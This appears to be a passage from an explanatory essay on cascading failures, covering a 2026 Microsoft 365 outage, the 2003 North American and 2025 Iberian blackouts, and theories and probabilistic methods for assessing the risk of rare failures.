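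Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365大規模障害、なぜ復旧に時間がかかった？* (2026) reports that Microsoft engineers limited the amount and type of traffic to the affected servers, changed how traffic was distributed, and added virtual machines. They also wrote an update that restored the connection code to its pre-July state. According to El Cronista (2026), each server had to leave service, restart, receive the update, restart again and rejoin the others. Engineers updated the servers in large blocks, sometimes more than half a region at a time.

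This looks like a metastable failure, because the servers could not recover even after the American peak passed. But the July defect was still there, so it is hard to tell whether holding back traffic would have been enough without the update.

### How long the Microsoft outage lasted

Press reports of the outage's length range from "nearly 20 hours" in ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) to more than 24 hours in The Indian Express. Much of the disagreement probably comes from measuring different things.

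Microsoft's final report, as summarised in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), separates the time when customers were affected from the later period, when Microsoft monitored the service and cleared delayed email. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) gives the time when webmail returned to normal worldwide. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, reports when email began reaching his own organisation again. Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, uses complaints to Downdetector, a website where users report faults.

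| Duration | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 18 hours | Loss of email at one customer | Redmond |
| About 20 hours | Period in which worldwide complaints stayed at a fifth or more of their busiest hour | Kehoe |
| About 22 hours | Start of the outage until webmail was normal worldwide | Office Watch |
| 23 hours 50 minutes | First to last effect on customers, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November | 365Fanatic |
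| About 36 hours | Start of the outage until Microsoft declared it resolved | 365Fanatic |

The best figure for how long the service was impaired somewhere is 23 hours 50 minutes. Not every customer was without email for that long, because the severity varied by region, time and method of connection. Complaints are a rougher guide, since people often blame the wrong company. Complaints about Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level during the outage, and Kehoe thinks this was probably because messages to Outlook users were not getting through.

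### A protective action makes matters worse

The rerouting that overloaded Microsoft's servers was a safeguard. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* reports that Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who published the first explanation, said such rerouting "happens often" and normally keeps the service running. It works when the fault is confined to one server, because that server's users get better service elsewhere. But when a server has frozen under too much load, moving its users also moves the load that froze it to the next server.

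The same thing happened between regions. IBTimes UK reports that once North American capacity ran out, traffic moved to other parts of the world and caused disruption there too. Isolation between groups of servers should have contained the damage, but it failed "due to a separate issue" that Lamanna did not describe.

Safeguards had also helped create the conditions for the failure. Teams moved to the Exchange gateway because an automatic system was protecting it from a routing problem, and a fix introduced the defect itself. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related point in a television interview reported by The Indian Express. He said AI now helps companies find and repair more bugs, but having to install all those repairs "creates instability".

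Less than two weeks after the CrowdStrike crash, attackers caused a Microsoft outage by flooding the company's network with traffic. Microsoft found that an error in its defences had "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it", according to ITPro's *Microsoft says latest outage was caused by cyber attack*.

In each of these cases, a safeguard either faced a kind of fault it wasn't designed for or had a defect of its own. Neither problem is easy to remove. In *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, Hochstein (2026) lists the systems that companies add for reliability among the permanent sources of outages, because they also add complexity. These systems may still be worth having. Outage reports describe the day rerouting did harm and leave out the many days it worked, so they can't show whether a company would be better off without it.

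### Partitions and load shedding

Engineers can limit the spread by dividing a system into partitions that do not share load or take over each other's work. They call the barriers between partitions bulkheads, after the walls that stop water from flooding a whole ship. Nadella said Microsoft should have had bulkheads to prevent a global outage.

Partitioning a system prevents its parts from sharing spare capacity. If the 100 servers are split into ten groups of ten, and each group needs eight servers to handle its load, a group can survive two failures but not three, whereas the undivided system could survive 20. If each server independently has a 5% chance of being down, a given group is overloaded about 1.2% of the time, and there is roughly an 11% chance that at least one of the ten is overloaded at any moment. The chance that the undivided system is overloaded, with at least 21 servers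 down, is less than one in ten million.

Partitions look much better when failures are not independent. The numbers above assume that they are, which makes partitions look like a mistake. If a defect or a surge of traffic knocks out three servers in one group and the overload takes down the rest of the group, users lose a tenth of the service. In the undivided system, a shared defect that knocks out 21 servers can bring down the whole service. A company that partitions its system accepts more small failures in return for some protection against a total one.

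Partitions protect a system only if nothing crosses them. Microsoft's gateway already had thousands of capacity units in separate regions, but traffic crossed between regions. Faulty software can cross them too. The July change was on gateway servers worldwide, so working partitions would not have removed the defect, although they might have kept other regions below the load that exposed it. Microsoft's planned changes include smaller failure zones, divided gateway capacity and a different response when Teams connections fail, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026).

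Another defence is load shedding, which means refusing some requests so that the system can answer the others. In the example, the cascade began when 79 servers had a load of 80, and refusing one request in 80 would have kept all of them from being overloaded. Shedding load early means refusing fewer requests, because with 40 servers left they would have to refuse half. Load shedding can also end a metastable failure by bringing the load below the level at which the system recovers. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* reports that load shedding has been one of Microsoft's priorities since November.

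Someone has to decide in advance which requests to refuse, and a hospital's email is hard to distinguish from anyone else's at the gateway. Refused users may also try again at once, which adds to the load. A server also has to be working well enough to refuse requests. Microsoft's defect was in the process that handled incoming connections, so a frozen gateway server probably could not have turned anyone away, and something in front of it would have had to do so.

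### Staged release

In a staged release, a company installs a change on a few machines, watches them, and then extends it to more. This is a good defence against identical copies failing together if the defect appears quickly. CrowdStrike's new rule crashed computers as soon as Falcon used it, so a trial on a small group of customers would almost certainly have caught it. The company had released new versions of Falcon in stages but sent rule files to everyone at once. It began staging those files after the crash.

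Microsoft released its July change in stages over several weeks and observed no problems, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Laboratory load tests had also missed the defect, because they used a different mix of traffic and mostly weaker machines with fewer cores, on which the contention was less severe.

A staged release tests a change only under the conditions that occur during the release. Microsoft's defect needed heavy traffic, Teams on the same gateway and missing capacity. If such a combination occurs on one day in 120, then by the formula for exposure, a three-week release has only a 16% chance of including such a day. Adding more servers to the trial would hardly help, because they would all run under the same conditions during those weeks. A laboratory test could have created the combination on purpose, but only with the right hardware and traffic.

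The long delay also slowed recovery. Lamanna said Microsoft's normal methods of reversing a change could not undo this one quickly because it was several months old. Engineers had to identify the change responsible and then build an update to reverse it. They began installing the update at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage started.

The release system can also fail. In September 2020 Microsoft had an update for Azure Active Directory, the service that checks people's identity when they sign in. Microsoft meant to send it to a test group with no customer data, but a bug in the release system sent it to all the groups at once, according to TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*. The bug also damaged the records needed for an automatic reversal, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis* (2020), so engineers had to reverse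 the update by hand. At one point only 17% of users in the United States could sign in.

Cautious releases also delay urgent security fixes, which matters when attackers may already know about a weakness. Microsoft now wants to take these fixes from detection to safe worldwide installation within an hour, whereas one recent urgent fix took five or six days. But an hour is too short to cover a full daily traffic cycle, and Microsoft's defect appeared only at the daily peak.

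### Diverse designs

If identical copies fail together, one remedy is to have several teams write separate programs for the same task and use the majority answer. This works very well if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

Researchers had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program passed an acceptance test, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of them.

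If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input fewer than 130 times. They did so 1,255 times, about ten times as often. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together. Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs because those inputs were hard.

Using diverse programs would still have reduced errors in this experiment. The published counts imply that a vote among three randomly chosen programs would have been wrong on about 37 inputs in a million, roughly 19 times fewer than the 700 or so for a single average program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong on about one input in a million. Students wrote these programs for one small task, so the exact ratio may not apply to professional teams. Professionals' programs probably also share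 failures, though, because professionals too find some cases harder than others and work from the same specification.

Microsoft had diversity of this kind in November 2026. It maintains two gateway systems that it calls "independent and heterogeneous": they differ in design, so a defect in one need not exist in the other. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved to the second gateway during the outage and recovered earlier than email. Some of their functions, such as the Teams calendar, stayed broken because they need data from Exchange Online. Office Watch reports that Exchange Online could not move "for scale reasons".

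## Whether the trigger or the state of the system matters more

Microsoft's gateway servers had coped with rerouted traffic many times before the day it overwhelmed them. A rare event can come just before a collapse without being what made the collapse possible. One way to check is to ask whether the system would have failed without that event. In two very large blackouts, most of the individual triggers look replaceable, and the condition of the grid explains more than they do.

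### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003 an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power, some of them for four days. The blackout began in northern Ohio, on the grid of the power company FirstEnergy.

Grid operators must keep the grid able to survive the loss of any single component, such as a generator or a power line, and be ready for another loss within 30 minutes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that at 15:05 the grid met this standard for each of more than 800 possible losses. The day was hot but not exceptional, and FirstEnergy had once carried 9% more load than it did that day.

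Then a major line touched a tree and shut down. A second line did the same at 15:32 and a third at 15:41. All three were carrying less than their rated load, the first only 44% of it. Their power moved to smaller lines, which began to fail too. At 16:05:57 a line called Sammis-Star disconnected because a protective relay registered heavy load as a short circuit, and within about seven minutes the blackout had spread across the region. FirstEnergy's operators missed most of what happened in the first hour because their alarm software had failed at 14:14 without their knowledge.

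The Task Force did not test the removal of every event, so the answers below are partly judgement.

| Event or condition | Would the collapse have been avoided without it? |
|---|---|
| Generators and voltage equipment out of service that day | Probably not, though they reduced the margin |
| Loss of the first line | Perhaps that day, but trees had also grown too close to other lines |
| Overgrown trees | Very probably, since all three major lines would have stayed in service |
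| Failed alarms | Quite possibly, since operators had an hour in which to cut demand |
| Loss of Sammis-Star | Probably only delayed, because the lines around it were failing |

The trees and the alarms probably mattered most. Both problems were already present when the first line failed. The trees had been growing for years, and the alarms had been silent for almost an hour. Any single tree contact matters less, because another could have happened instead.

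Timing still mattered. The first two lines failed about 26 minutes apart, so even operators who followed the 30-minute rule might not have finished preparing for the next loss. But they would at least have known they had a problem. Investigators estimated that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star failed might have stopped the cascade. That was more than a fifth of the area's load, a drastic cut for operators who thought conditions were normal.

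The Task Force concluded that no electrical condition before 15:05 directly caused the blackout, because the grid was secure at that time. That conclusion seems too strong. The security test showed that the grid could survive one loss, but the grid then suffered three. The test did not cover pairs of losses, and with 800 possible losses there are 319,600 pairs. Low reserves that are harmless after one loss can be decisive after the third. The Task Force itself described the Cleveland-Akron area as highly vulnerable to voltage instability and criticised FirstEnergy for never doing the studies that would have revealed this.

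### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. In its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first European blackout caused by excess voltage.

The explanation depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. When a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less, and the voltage rose. If it rose far enough, protective relays disconnected other plants, which raised the voltage further.

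About half an hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid twice began to swing up and down. Operators stopped the swings by reconnecting ten lines, reducing exports to France and disconnecting some reactors (coils that absorb reactive power). *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that these actions also raised the voltage. The voltage was still within limits at 12:32, when the final sequence began.

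| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, cutting off 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, cutting off 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France opens |

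It is hard to find a single event whose removal would have prevented the blackout. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that none of the factors the panel identified would have caused the collapse alone. The Granada transformer's disconnection is the most obvious trigger, but voltages were already rising in many places before it happened.

The investigating panel does not know what set off some of the early disconnections. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that plant owners had no fault recordings for them. The panel could still explain the collapse, which suggests that the exact trigger was not very important. However, an unrecorded event could have mattered more than anyone realises.

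The panel's simulations give better evidence about the state of the grid. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. According to the passages quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), more inertia (the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in speed) would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's. Bialek adds that automatic cuts in demand worsened the voltage problem, but blocking them would not have prevented the blackout either.

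Portugal offers a rough comparison, because it had similar conditions that day but no voltage problem of its own until the Spanish cascade spread to its grid. Its larger renewable plants helped to control voltage, and none of its generators disconnected until the cascade was well under way. Portugal also had a lower voltage limit and a different grid, so voltage control by those plants may not fully explain the difference.

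### The same trigger in a different state

Computer models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can change the system and repeat the same trigger. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, built a method that predicts which events will cause plants to disconnect one after another. They checked it against detailed simulations of four test grids, and for each grid they selected the event with the largest predicted cascade.

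| Test grid | Other plants disconnected | The same event when plants control voltage |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 39 | 11 | 2 |
| NPCC | 4 | 0 |
| GBnetwork | 17 | 1 |
| Kundur | 0 | 0 |

The trigger was identical in both columns, so the different outcomes came from the change in how the plants responded to voltage. The researchers also built a 2,000-bus grid (a bus is a connection point) that resembled Spain before the blackout. A reduction in renewable output brought down the affected area, but no plant disconnected when the plants controlled voltage. The method flagged 46 of 74 possible events on that grid as dangerous. Some may have been false alarms because the method is conservative, but a grid with dozens of possible triggers can fail without a very unusual event.

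Their results also show that triggers matter. Of 185 events on the four test grids, only 55 made another plant disconnect, so a grid in poor condition can survive many events before one causes it to fail. All of this evidence comes from simulations, and the researchers have not yet compared their method with measurements from a real grid.

Albustami and Taha conclude that the blackout's exact path was a "black swan", a rare event that is hard to predict, but its mechanism was a "gray rhino", a visible danger that people neglect. This division is sensible because nobody could have predicted the order of events that minute, but the narrow voltage margins and slow, manually operated reactors were visible beforehand.

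### The simplest cascade model

The role of the system's state is easiest to see in a model with one number. Suppose each failure causes λ further failures on average. A trigger then causes λ failures, which cause λ² more, and so on. Including the trigger, the expected total is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ), if λ is below 1

Mathematicians call this a branching process. The table also gives two probabilities, calculated by assuming that the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice when many parts each have a small chance of failing.

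| λ | Expected total failures | Chance that the trigger causes nothing more | Chance of at least 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | Less than one in ten billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 7% |

The trigger is the same in every row. At λ = 0.99, more than a third of triggers still cause no further failure, so a few harmless incidents are weak evidence of how close a system is to collapse. At λ = 1 or above, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade can continue until there are no parts left to fail.

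In this model, the state of the system matters most when λ is close to 1. Reducing λ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the expected number of failures by 90%, as much as preventing nine triggers in ten does at any λ. Reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts it by only 17%, so preventing triggers may work better in a system where failures rarely spread.

Real cascades don't have a fixed λ. In Spain, each disconnection raised the voltage and left the remaining plants with less margin, so λ presumably rose during the cascade. The model also leaves out the self-sustaining overloads that Bronson and colleagues found in metastable failures. Still, it explains how the same broken line can need only a minor repair on one day and cause a regional blackout on another.

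### Do systems drift towards the edge?

If λ could take any value, few systems would have a λ close to 1 by chance. *Self-Organized Criticality* (1987), by Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld, gives a reason why many might. Their best-known model is a pile of sand on a square grid. Grains fall one at a time, and any square that reaches four grains topples and sends one to each neighbour, which may then topple too. Grains sent past the edge fall off. Eventually the pile reaches a state where one more grain may do nothing or may start an avalanche across most of the grid. Large and small avalanches begin in the same way, so studying the grain that started a large one would not explain its size.

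Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole applied this idea to electricity in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004). Like added sand, growing demand and pressure to save money push a grid closer to its limits. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the parts that failed, which moves the grid back from those limits. In the long run, these forces could hold the grid near the point where cascades of every size occur.

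The theory predicts that blackout sizes will roughly follow a power law, meaning that the frequency of blackouts of a given size is inversely proportional to that size raised to a fixed power, called the exponent. The researchers found this pattern in 15 years of North American blackouts. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007), a later review by Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, put the exponent between 1 and 2, a range that includes the 1.5 given by a branching process at λ = 1.

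Clauset, Shalizi and Newman estimated a different exponent, 2.3 give or take 0.3, in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009). They used 211 American blackouts between 1984 and 2002, measured by the number of customers affected. With an exponent of 1.5, blackouts at least ten times as large are only about three times rarer, and the few largest do most of the total damage. With 2.3, they are about 20 times rarer, and the smaller ones do more damage in total. But the two estimates are based partly on different measures of size, so they do not flatly contradict each other.

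The power-law fit is also uncertain. Clauset and colleagues found that a power law described only the 59 blackouts that affected more than about 230,000 customers. A lognormal distribution, which also has a long tail but does not imply a critical point, fitted about equally well. Hines, Apt and Talukdar, in *Large Blackouts in North America* (2009), were more confident of a power law. They also found that large blackouts had not become rarer between 1984 and 2006, despite decades of engineering improvements. Self-organised criticality predicts this, but ageing equipment or changes in the electricity market could also explain it.

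If the theory is right, preventing triggers will help less than expected. In grid simulations by Carreras and colleagues, some measures that reduced small blackouts made large ones more frequent, because the grid ran closer to its limits between blackouts. Operators would do better to maintain spare margin, even after a few quiet years.

### Robust to the expected, fragile to the rest

Jean Carlson and John Doyle objected that power grids differ from sandpiles because people design them. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), they showed that careful design can also produce power laws, without a critical point. Their example is a forest whose owner knows where sparks usually land and places firebreaks to save as much timber as possible.

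In a simplified example, the western half of a forest gets 100 sparks a year and the eastern half gets one. The owner can afford 11 km of firebreaks, and the area each fire burns, in hectares, is 10 divided by the kilometres of firebreak in that half. The owner minimises the expected loss by putting 10 km in the west and 1 km in the east.

| Firebreaks | Hectares burnt in a usual year | Hectares burnt if the spark rates swap |
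|---|---|---|
| 10 km west, 1 km east | 110 | 1,001 |
| 5.5 km in each half | 184 | 184 |

The tuned forest does better as long as the sparks fall where the owner expects them. When they fall elsewhere, it loses nine times as much timber, although the number of sparks is unchanged. Even in a usual year, its largest fire comes from the rare spark in the east.

Carlson and Doyle's forest model is the best case for the claim that rare triggers are pivotal. A catastrophe there usually needs a special trigger, unlike one in a sandpile, because the design has already made the common triggers harmless. But the rare trigger can cause a catastrophe only because of where the owner put the firebreaks, so the state of the system still matters.

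Both accounts predict power laws, so it is hard to choose between them using blackout statistics, and the details of individual blackouts help more. Iberia's emergency plans fit Carlson and Doyle's account quite well. Engineers had designed the plans for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. The plans worked as designed, but they included no good response to a rapid rise in voltage. The Ohio grid was likewise prepared for any single loss, but not for losing several lines that had trees under them.

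Neither grid was finely tuned, however. Several large Spanish generators matched the required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time, and some plants had relays that disconnected them below the permitted voltage. FirstEnergy had neglected the trees near its power lines. These were ordinary lapses, not results of an efficient design, so Carlson and Doyle explain the gaps in the emergency plans better than they explain why the grids needed those plans.

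Their account implies that designers should test a system against shocks they do not expect and give up some efficiency to survive them. It doesn't explain how to choose those shocks. That choice matters because protecting the east of the forest means more fires in the west.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because they have complex interactions and are tightly coupled. In a system with complex interactions, small failures combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand in time. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and no easy way to stop. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the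 system, not because they are frequent.

On the view that the state of the system matters more, the trigger is almost irrelevant. A stuck valve or a faulty gauge is trivial by itself, and if one combination of small failures does not occur, another eventually will. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add interactions of their own.

Spain fits this description well. Operators fixed one problem but made another worse, and the final collapse took less than 90 seconds. Ohio fits only partly. Events were tightly coupled in the last few minutes but not in the hour before, and the problem was simple enough for informed operators to understand. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but with fairly simple interactions, though Bialek's account suggests the interactions are becoming less simple. Engineers understand a single inverter, the device that connects a solar plant to the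 grid, but do not yet understand how thousands behave together.

Perrow advised simplifying systems, loosening their coupling, and, where alternatives exist, abandoning those whose accidents would be catastrophic. He put nuclear power and nuclear weapons in that last group. But his theory gives no rate of accidents, so a long safe record does not refute it, since an accident may still be coming. Nor does one accident confirm it, since better management might have prevented that accident.

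### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers led by Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin looked for organisations that had few accidents even though Perrow's theory predicted many. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the power operations of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility.

Perrow had argued that such systems face an impossible choice, because tight coupling requires strict central control while complex interactions require people on the spot to use their judgement. The researchers found crews who did both. On a carrier, officers give orders in the usual way during quiet periods, but when flying becomes intense, whoever knows most about the problem takes charge, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews also train constantly and report small mistakes instead of hiding them.

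FirstEnergy was close to the opposite. According to the Task Force, it had no procedure to keep operators informed of whether their monitoring tools worked, and its computer staff and operators did not communicate effectively. An organisation with better habits could probably have prevented the blackout on the same grid, with the same trees, which seriously weakens the idea that the accident was inevitable. In Spain, good habits could have helped only before 12:32, because manual action was far too slow after that.

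One weakness of the studies is that the researchers picked organisations with good records, some of which may have been lucky. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which had an excellent record. He had expected the evidence to favour the high-reliability view, but he found a series of alarming near misses and officials who had reasons to play them down. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained these findings better.

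### Leveson's criticism of both

Nancy Leveson thinks both sides confuse reliability with safety. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out that a system can have an accident even when every part does exactly what its designers specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software treated the jolt of the unfolding legs as a touchdown and switched off the engines. The sensors and the software both worked as specified.

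They object that Perrow is too pessimistic because he mostly considers failed parts and their backups, and overlooks other ways to make a design safe. They also doubt that aircraft carriers and air traffic control show how to run a dangerous new technology. These organisations use well-understood equipment, change it slowly and can usually delay a flight when conditions look bad, which a company under commercial pressure may not be able to copy.

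Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers decide what must never happen, then ask who or what prevents it and how they would know if it was about to happen. In Spain, the voltage at each plant had to stay below the level at which its relay would disconnect it. The renewable plants did not respond to voltage, someone had to switch the reactors by hand, and the grid operator could not see in real time whether conventional generators were absorbing the required reactive power. In Ohio, operators had to keep the grid able to withstand its next loss, but their only warning system had failed without their knowledge.

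This approach looks more useful for prevention than searching for the trigger, because engineers can find a missing control without guessing which event will expose it. UKERC notes that Spain's grid operator had already identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules. However, investigators can describe almost any accident afterwards as a failure of control. A fairer test of the approach is how many dangerous gaps it helps engineers find in systems that have not failed yet, and how many harmless ones they have to fix along the way.

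## Why risk assessments leave rare cases out

Engineers can seldom fix every gap they find in a working system, so they need a way to rank the gaps. Since the 1970s many of them have used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the probability of an accident from a list of scenarios and the failure rates of parts. PRA has exposed weaknesses, but it can leave out a rare case when engineers list the scenarios, multiply the probabilities, test the parts, or interpret years of operation without an accident. Several of these mistakes preceded the nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011.

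### How the calculation works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines risk in terms of what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

In a hypothetical nuclear plant, the reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so electric pumps have to keep cooling it. If the grid fails, two diesel generators should start. If neither does, batteries keep the cooling going for eight hours while staff try to restore power. The grid fails about once in ten years, each generator fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and staff restore power in time in nine cases out of ten.

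An event tree begins with one initiating event, here the loss of the grid, and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail.

| Generators | Power back within eight hours? | Result | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one starts | Not needed | Safe | Almost 0.1 |
| Both fail | Yes | Safe | 0.00000009 |
| Both fail | No | Damaged reactor | 0.00000001 |

Each frequency is a product. For the last row it is 0.1 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one damaged reactor in 100 million years.

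The generators' failure rate comes from a fault tree, which starts with a failure and works back to its possible causes. Suppose that in 10,000 attempts to start a generator, a dead starter battery causes 5 failures, blocked fuel causes 3, and a valve left closed after maintenance causes 2. Any one of these is enough, so the engineers add the probabilities and get 10 in 10,000. When several things must go wrong together, as with the two generators, they multiply the probabilities. A real assessment has many event trees, with fault trees behind their branches, but the arithmetic is the same.

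### Scenarios that nobody listed

A scenario missing from the trees adds nothing to the total, as if it were impossible. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts off the invented plant's grid connection and disables both generators and the batteries. The reactor would then be damaged about once in 1,000 years, which is 100,000 times as often as calculated. More accurate data on starter batteries would not correct this error, but a rough guess at the frequency of floods would greatly reduce it, even if the guess were ten times too high or too low.

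Engineers may also list a scenario and then drop it as too unlikely to matter. Dropping one such scenario is sensible, but dropping many is risky because their probabilities add up. If each of a thousand dropped scenarios would cause an accident slightly less than once in 10 million years, together they would cause almost one every 10,000 years.

Nobody can calculate how many possible failures a risk assessment leaves out. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, makes this point about the first large nuclear assessment in *The Reactor Safety Study*. Fault trees were good at revealing unexpected weaknesses, but estimating the odds of a meltdown realistically also required enough data and engineers who could imagine the important accident sequences. Wellock calls this "a tall order for an accident that had never happened before". The designers of Ariane 5's guidance unit had an easier task because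 they had already thought of the oversized number, though they wrongly ruled it out.

### Backups that fail together

Multiplying the two generators' failure rates is correct only if they fail independently. But the same maintenance worker may leave both valves closed, or one delivery of bad fuel may fill both tanks. A simple correction is to assume that some fraction β of each generator's failures comes from causes that disable all the generators at once. If each generator's total failure rate is p, then

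chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at one in 1,000 and β at 10%, the first term is one in 10,000. The second is less than one in a million, so it hardly matters.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two generators | Three generators |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | One in 1,000,000 | One in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | One in 91,000 | One in 100,000 |
| 10% | One in 9,900 | One in 10,000 |
| 100% | One in 1,000 | One in 1,000 |

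Adding a third generator makes total failure a thousand times rarer in the top row, but barely reduces the risk when β is 10%. In that case, the plant's owner would do better to put one generator on a hill or buy one from a different manufacturer, because either change might reduce β.

For software, the mistake can be far larger. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider three programs that control a machine by majority vote once a second. Each program gives a wrong answer to one input in a million. If the programs fail independently, the chance of a wrong vote in a given hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

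Butler and Finelli think engineers can't test whether the programs fail independently at the level of reliability that matters. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two or more fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the programs were independent and calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low. Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's, in which 27 programs failed together far more often than independence would predict, can refute independence for fairly unreliable programs, but they can't confirm it for very reliable ones because the failures testers would need to observe almost never happen.

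*Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, still finds clear evidence that diverse backups bring some gain in reliability over a single version. A risk assessment needs a figure for that gain, but researchers disagree about how large it is.

### Tests that are too short

Engineers might be able to avoid this modelling by running the whole system for a long time and counting its failures. The count for a rare failure will usually be zero, so they need to know what they can infer from a zero about the failure rate.

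By the formula for exposure, the chance of no failure in n independent trials is about e^(−np) when p is small. A cautious tester asks how large p could be before a clean record became surprising, say before its probability fell below 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, that happens when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that

p is at most about 3/n

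Britain's flight plan program, for example, had processed about 15 million plans in five years before one of them stopped it. Until then, its record supported a failure rate of at most one in 5 million plans, which would allow a failure every 20 months at 3 million plans a year. NATS had done much better than that, but five years was too short to rule out luck.

The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the testers replay the same easy inputs, n goes up but they learn very little. The same arithmetic applies to test miles for driverless cars and test prompts for language models.

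Aircraft makers face a much harder target. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours. To show this by testing, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one machine running day and night, or 34 years for 10,000 machines.

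Butler and Finelli reach similar numbers by calculating how long a tester would have to wait, on average, to see one failure of a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. The wait is over a million years with one copy on test and 114,000 years with ten, which they regard as about the most a manufacturer could afford for such expensive systems.

Repairing defects as testers find them lowers a program's failure rate, but reaching the rate required for a flight control system could still take far too long. Butler and Finelli estimated how long by extending the trend in failure rates from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after its sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 defects to reach the required rate. Each remaining defect would be rarer than the last and take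 longer to find, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the experiment's six programs, the wait for the last defect ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The paper makes an exception for systems that act rarely but run quickly, because testers can fit years of use into a short time. A system that handles one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it could meet the same target after an average test of 16 days. An emergency shutdown system is closer to this than an autopilot is. Even then, someone has to check that each answer was right, which may take longer than producing it.

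Littlewood and Strigini looked for other kinds of evidence that could fill the gap. Their best-known argument, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), concerns an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate. After the program has run for t hours without failing, the observer should give it a probability of t/(t + s) of running for another s hours without failing. By this formula, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and about a 1% chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which is far higher than one in a billion.

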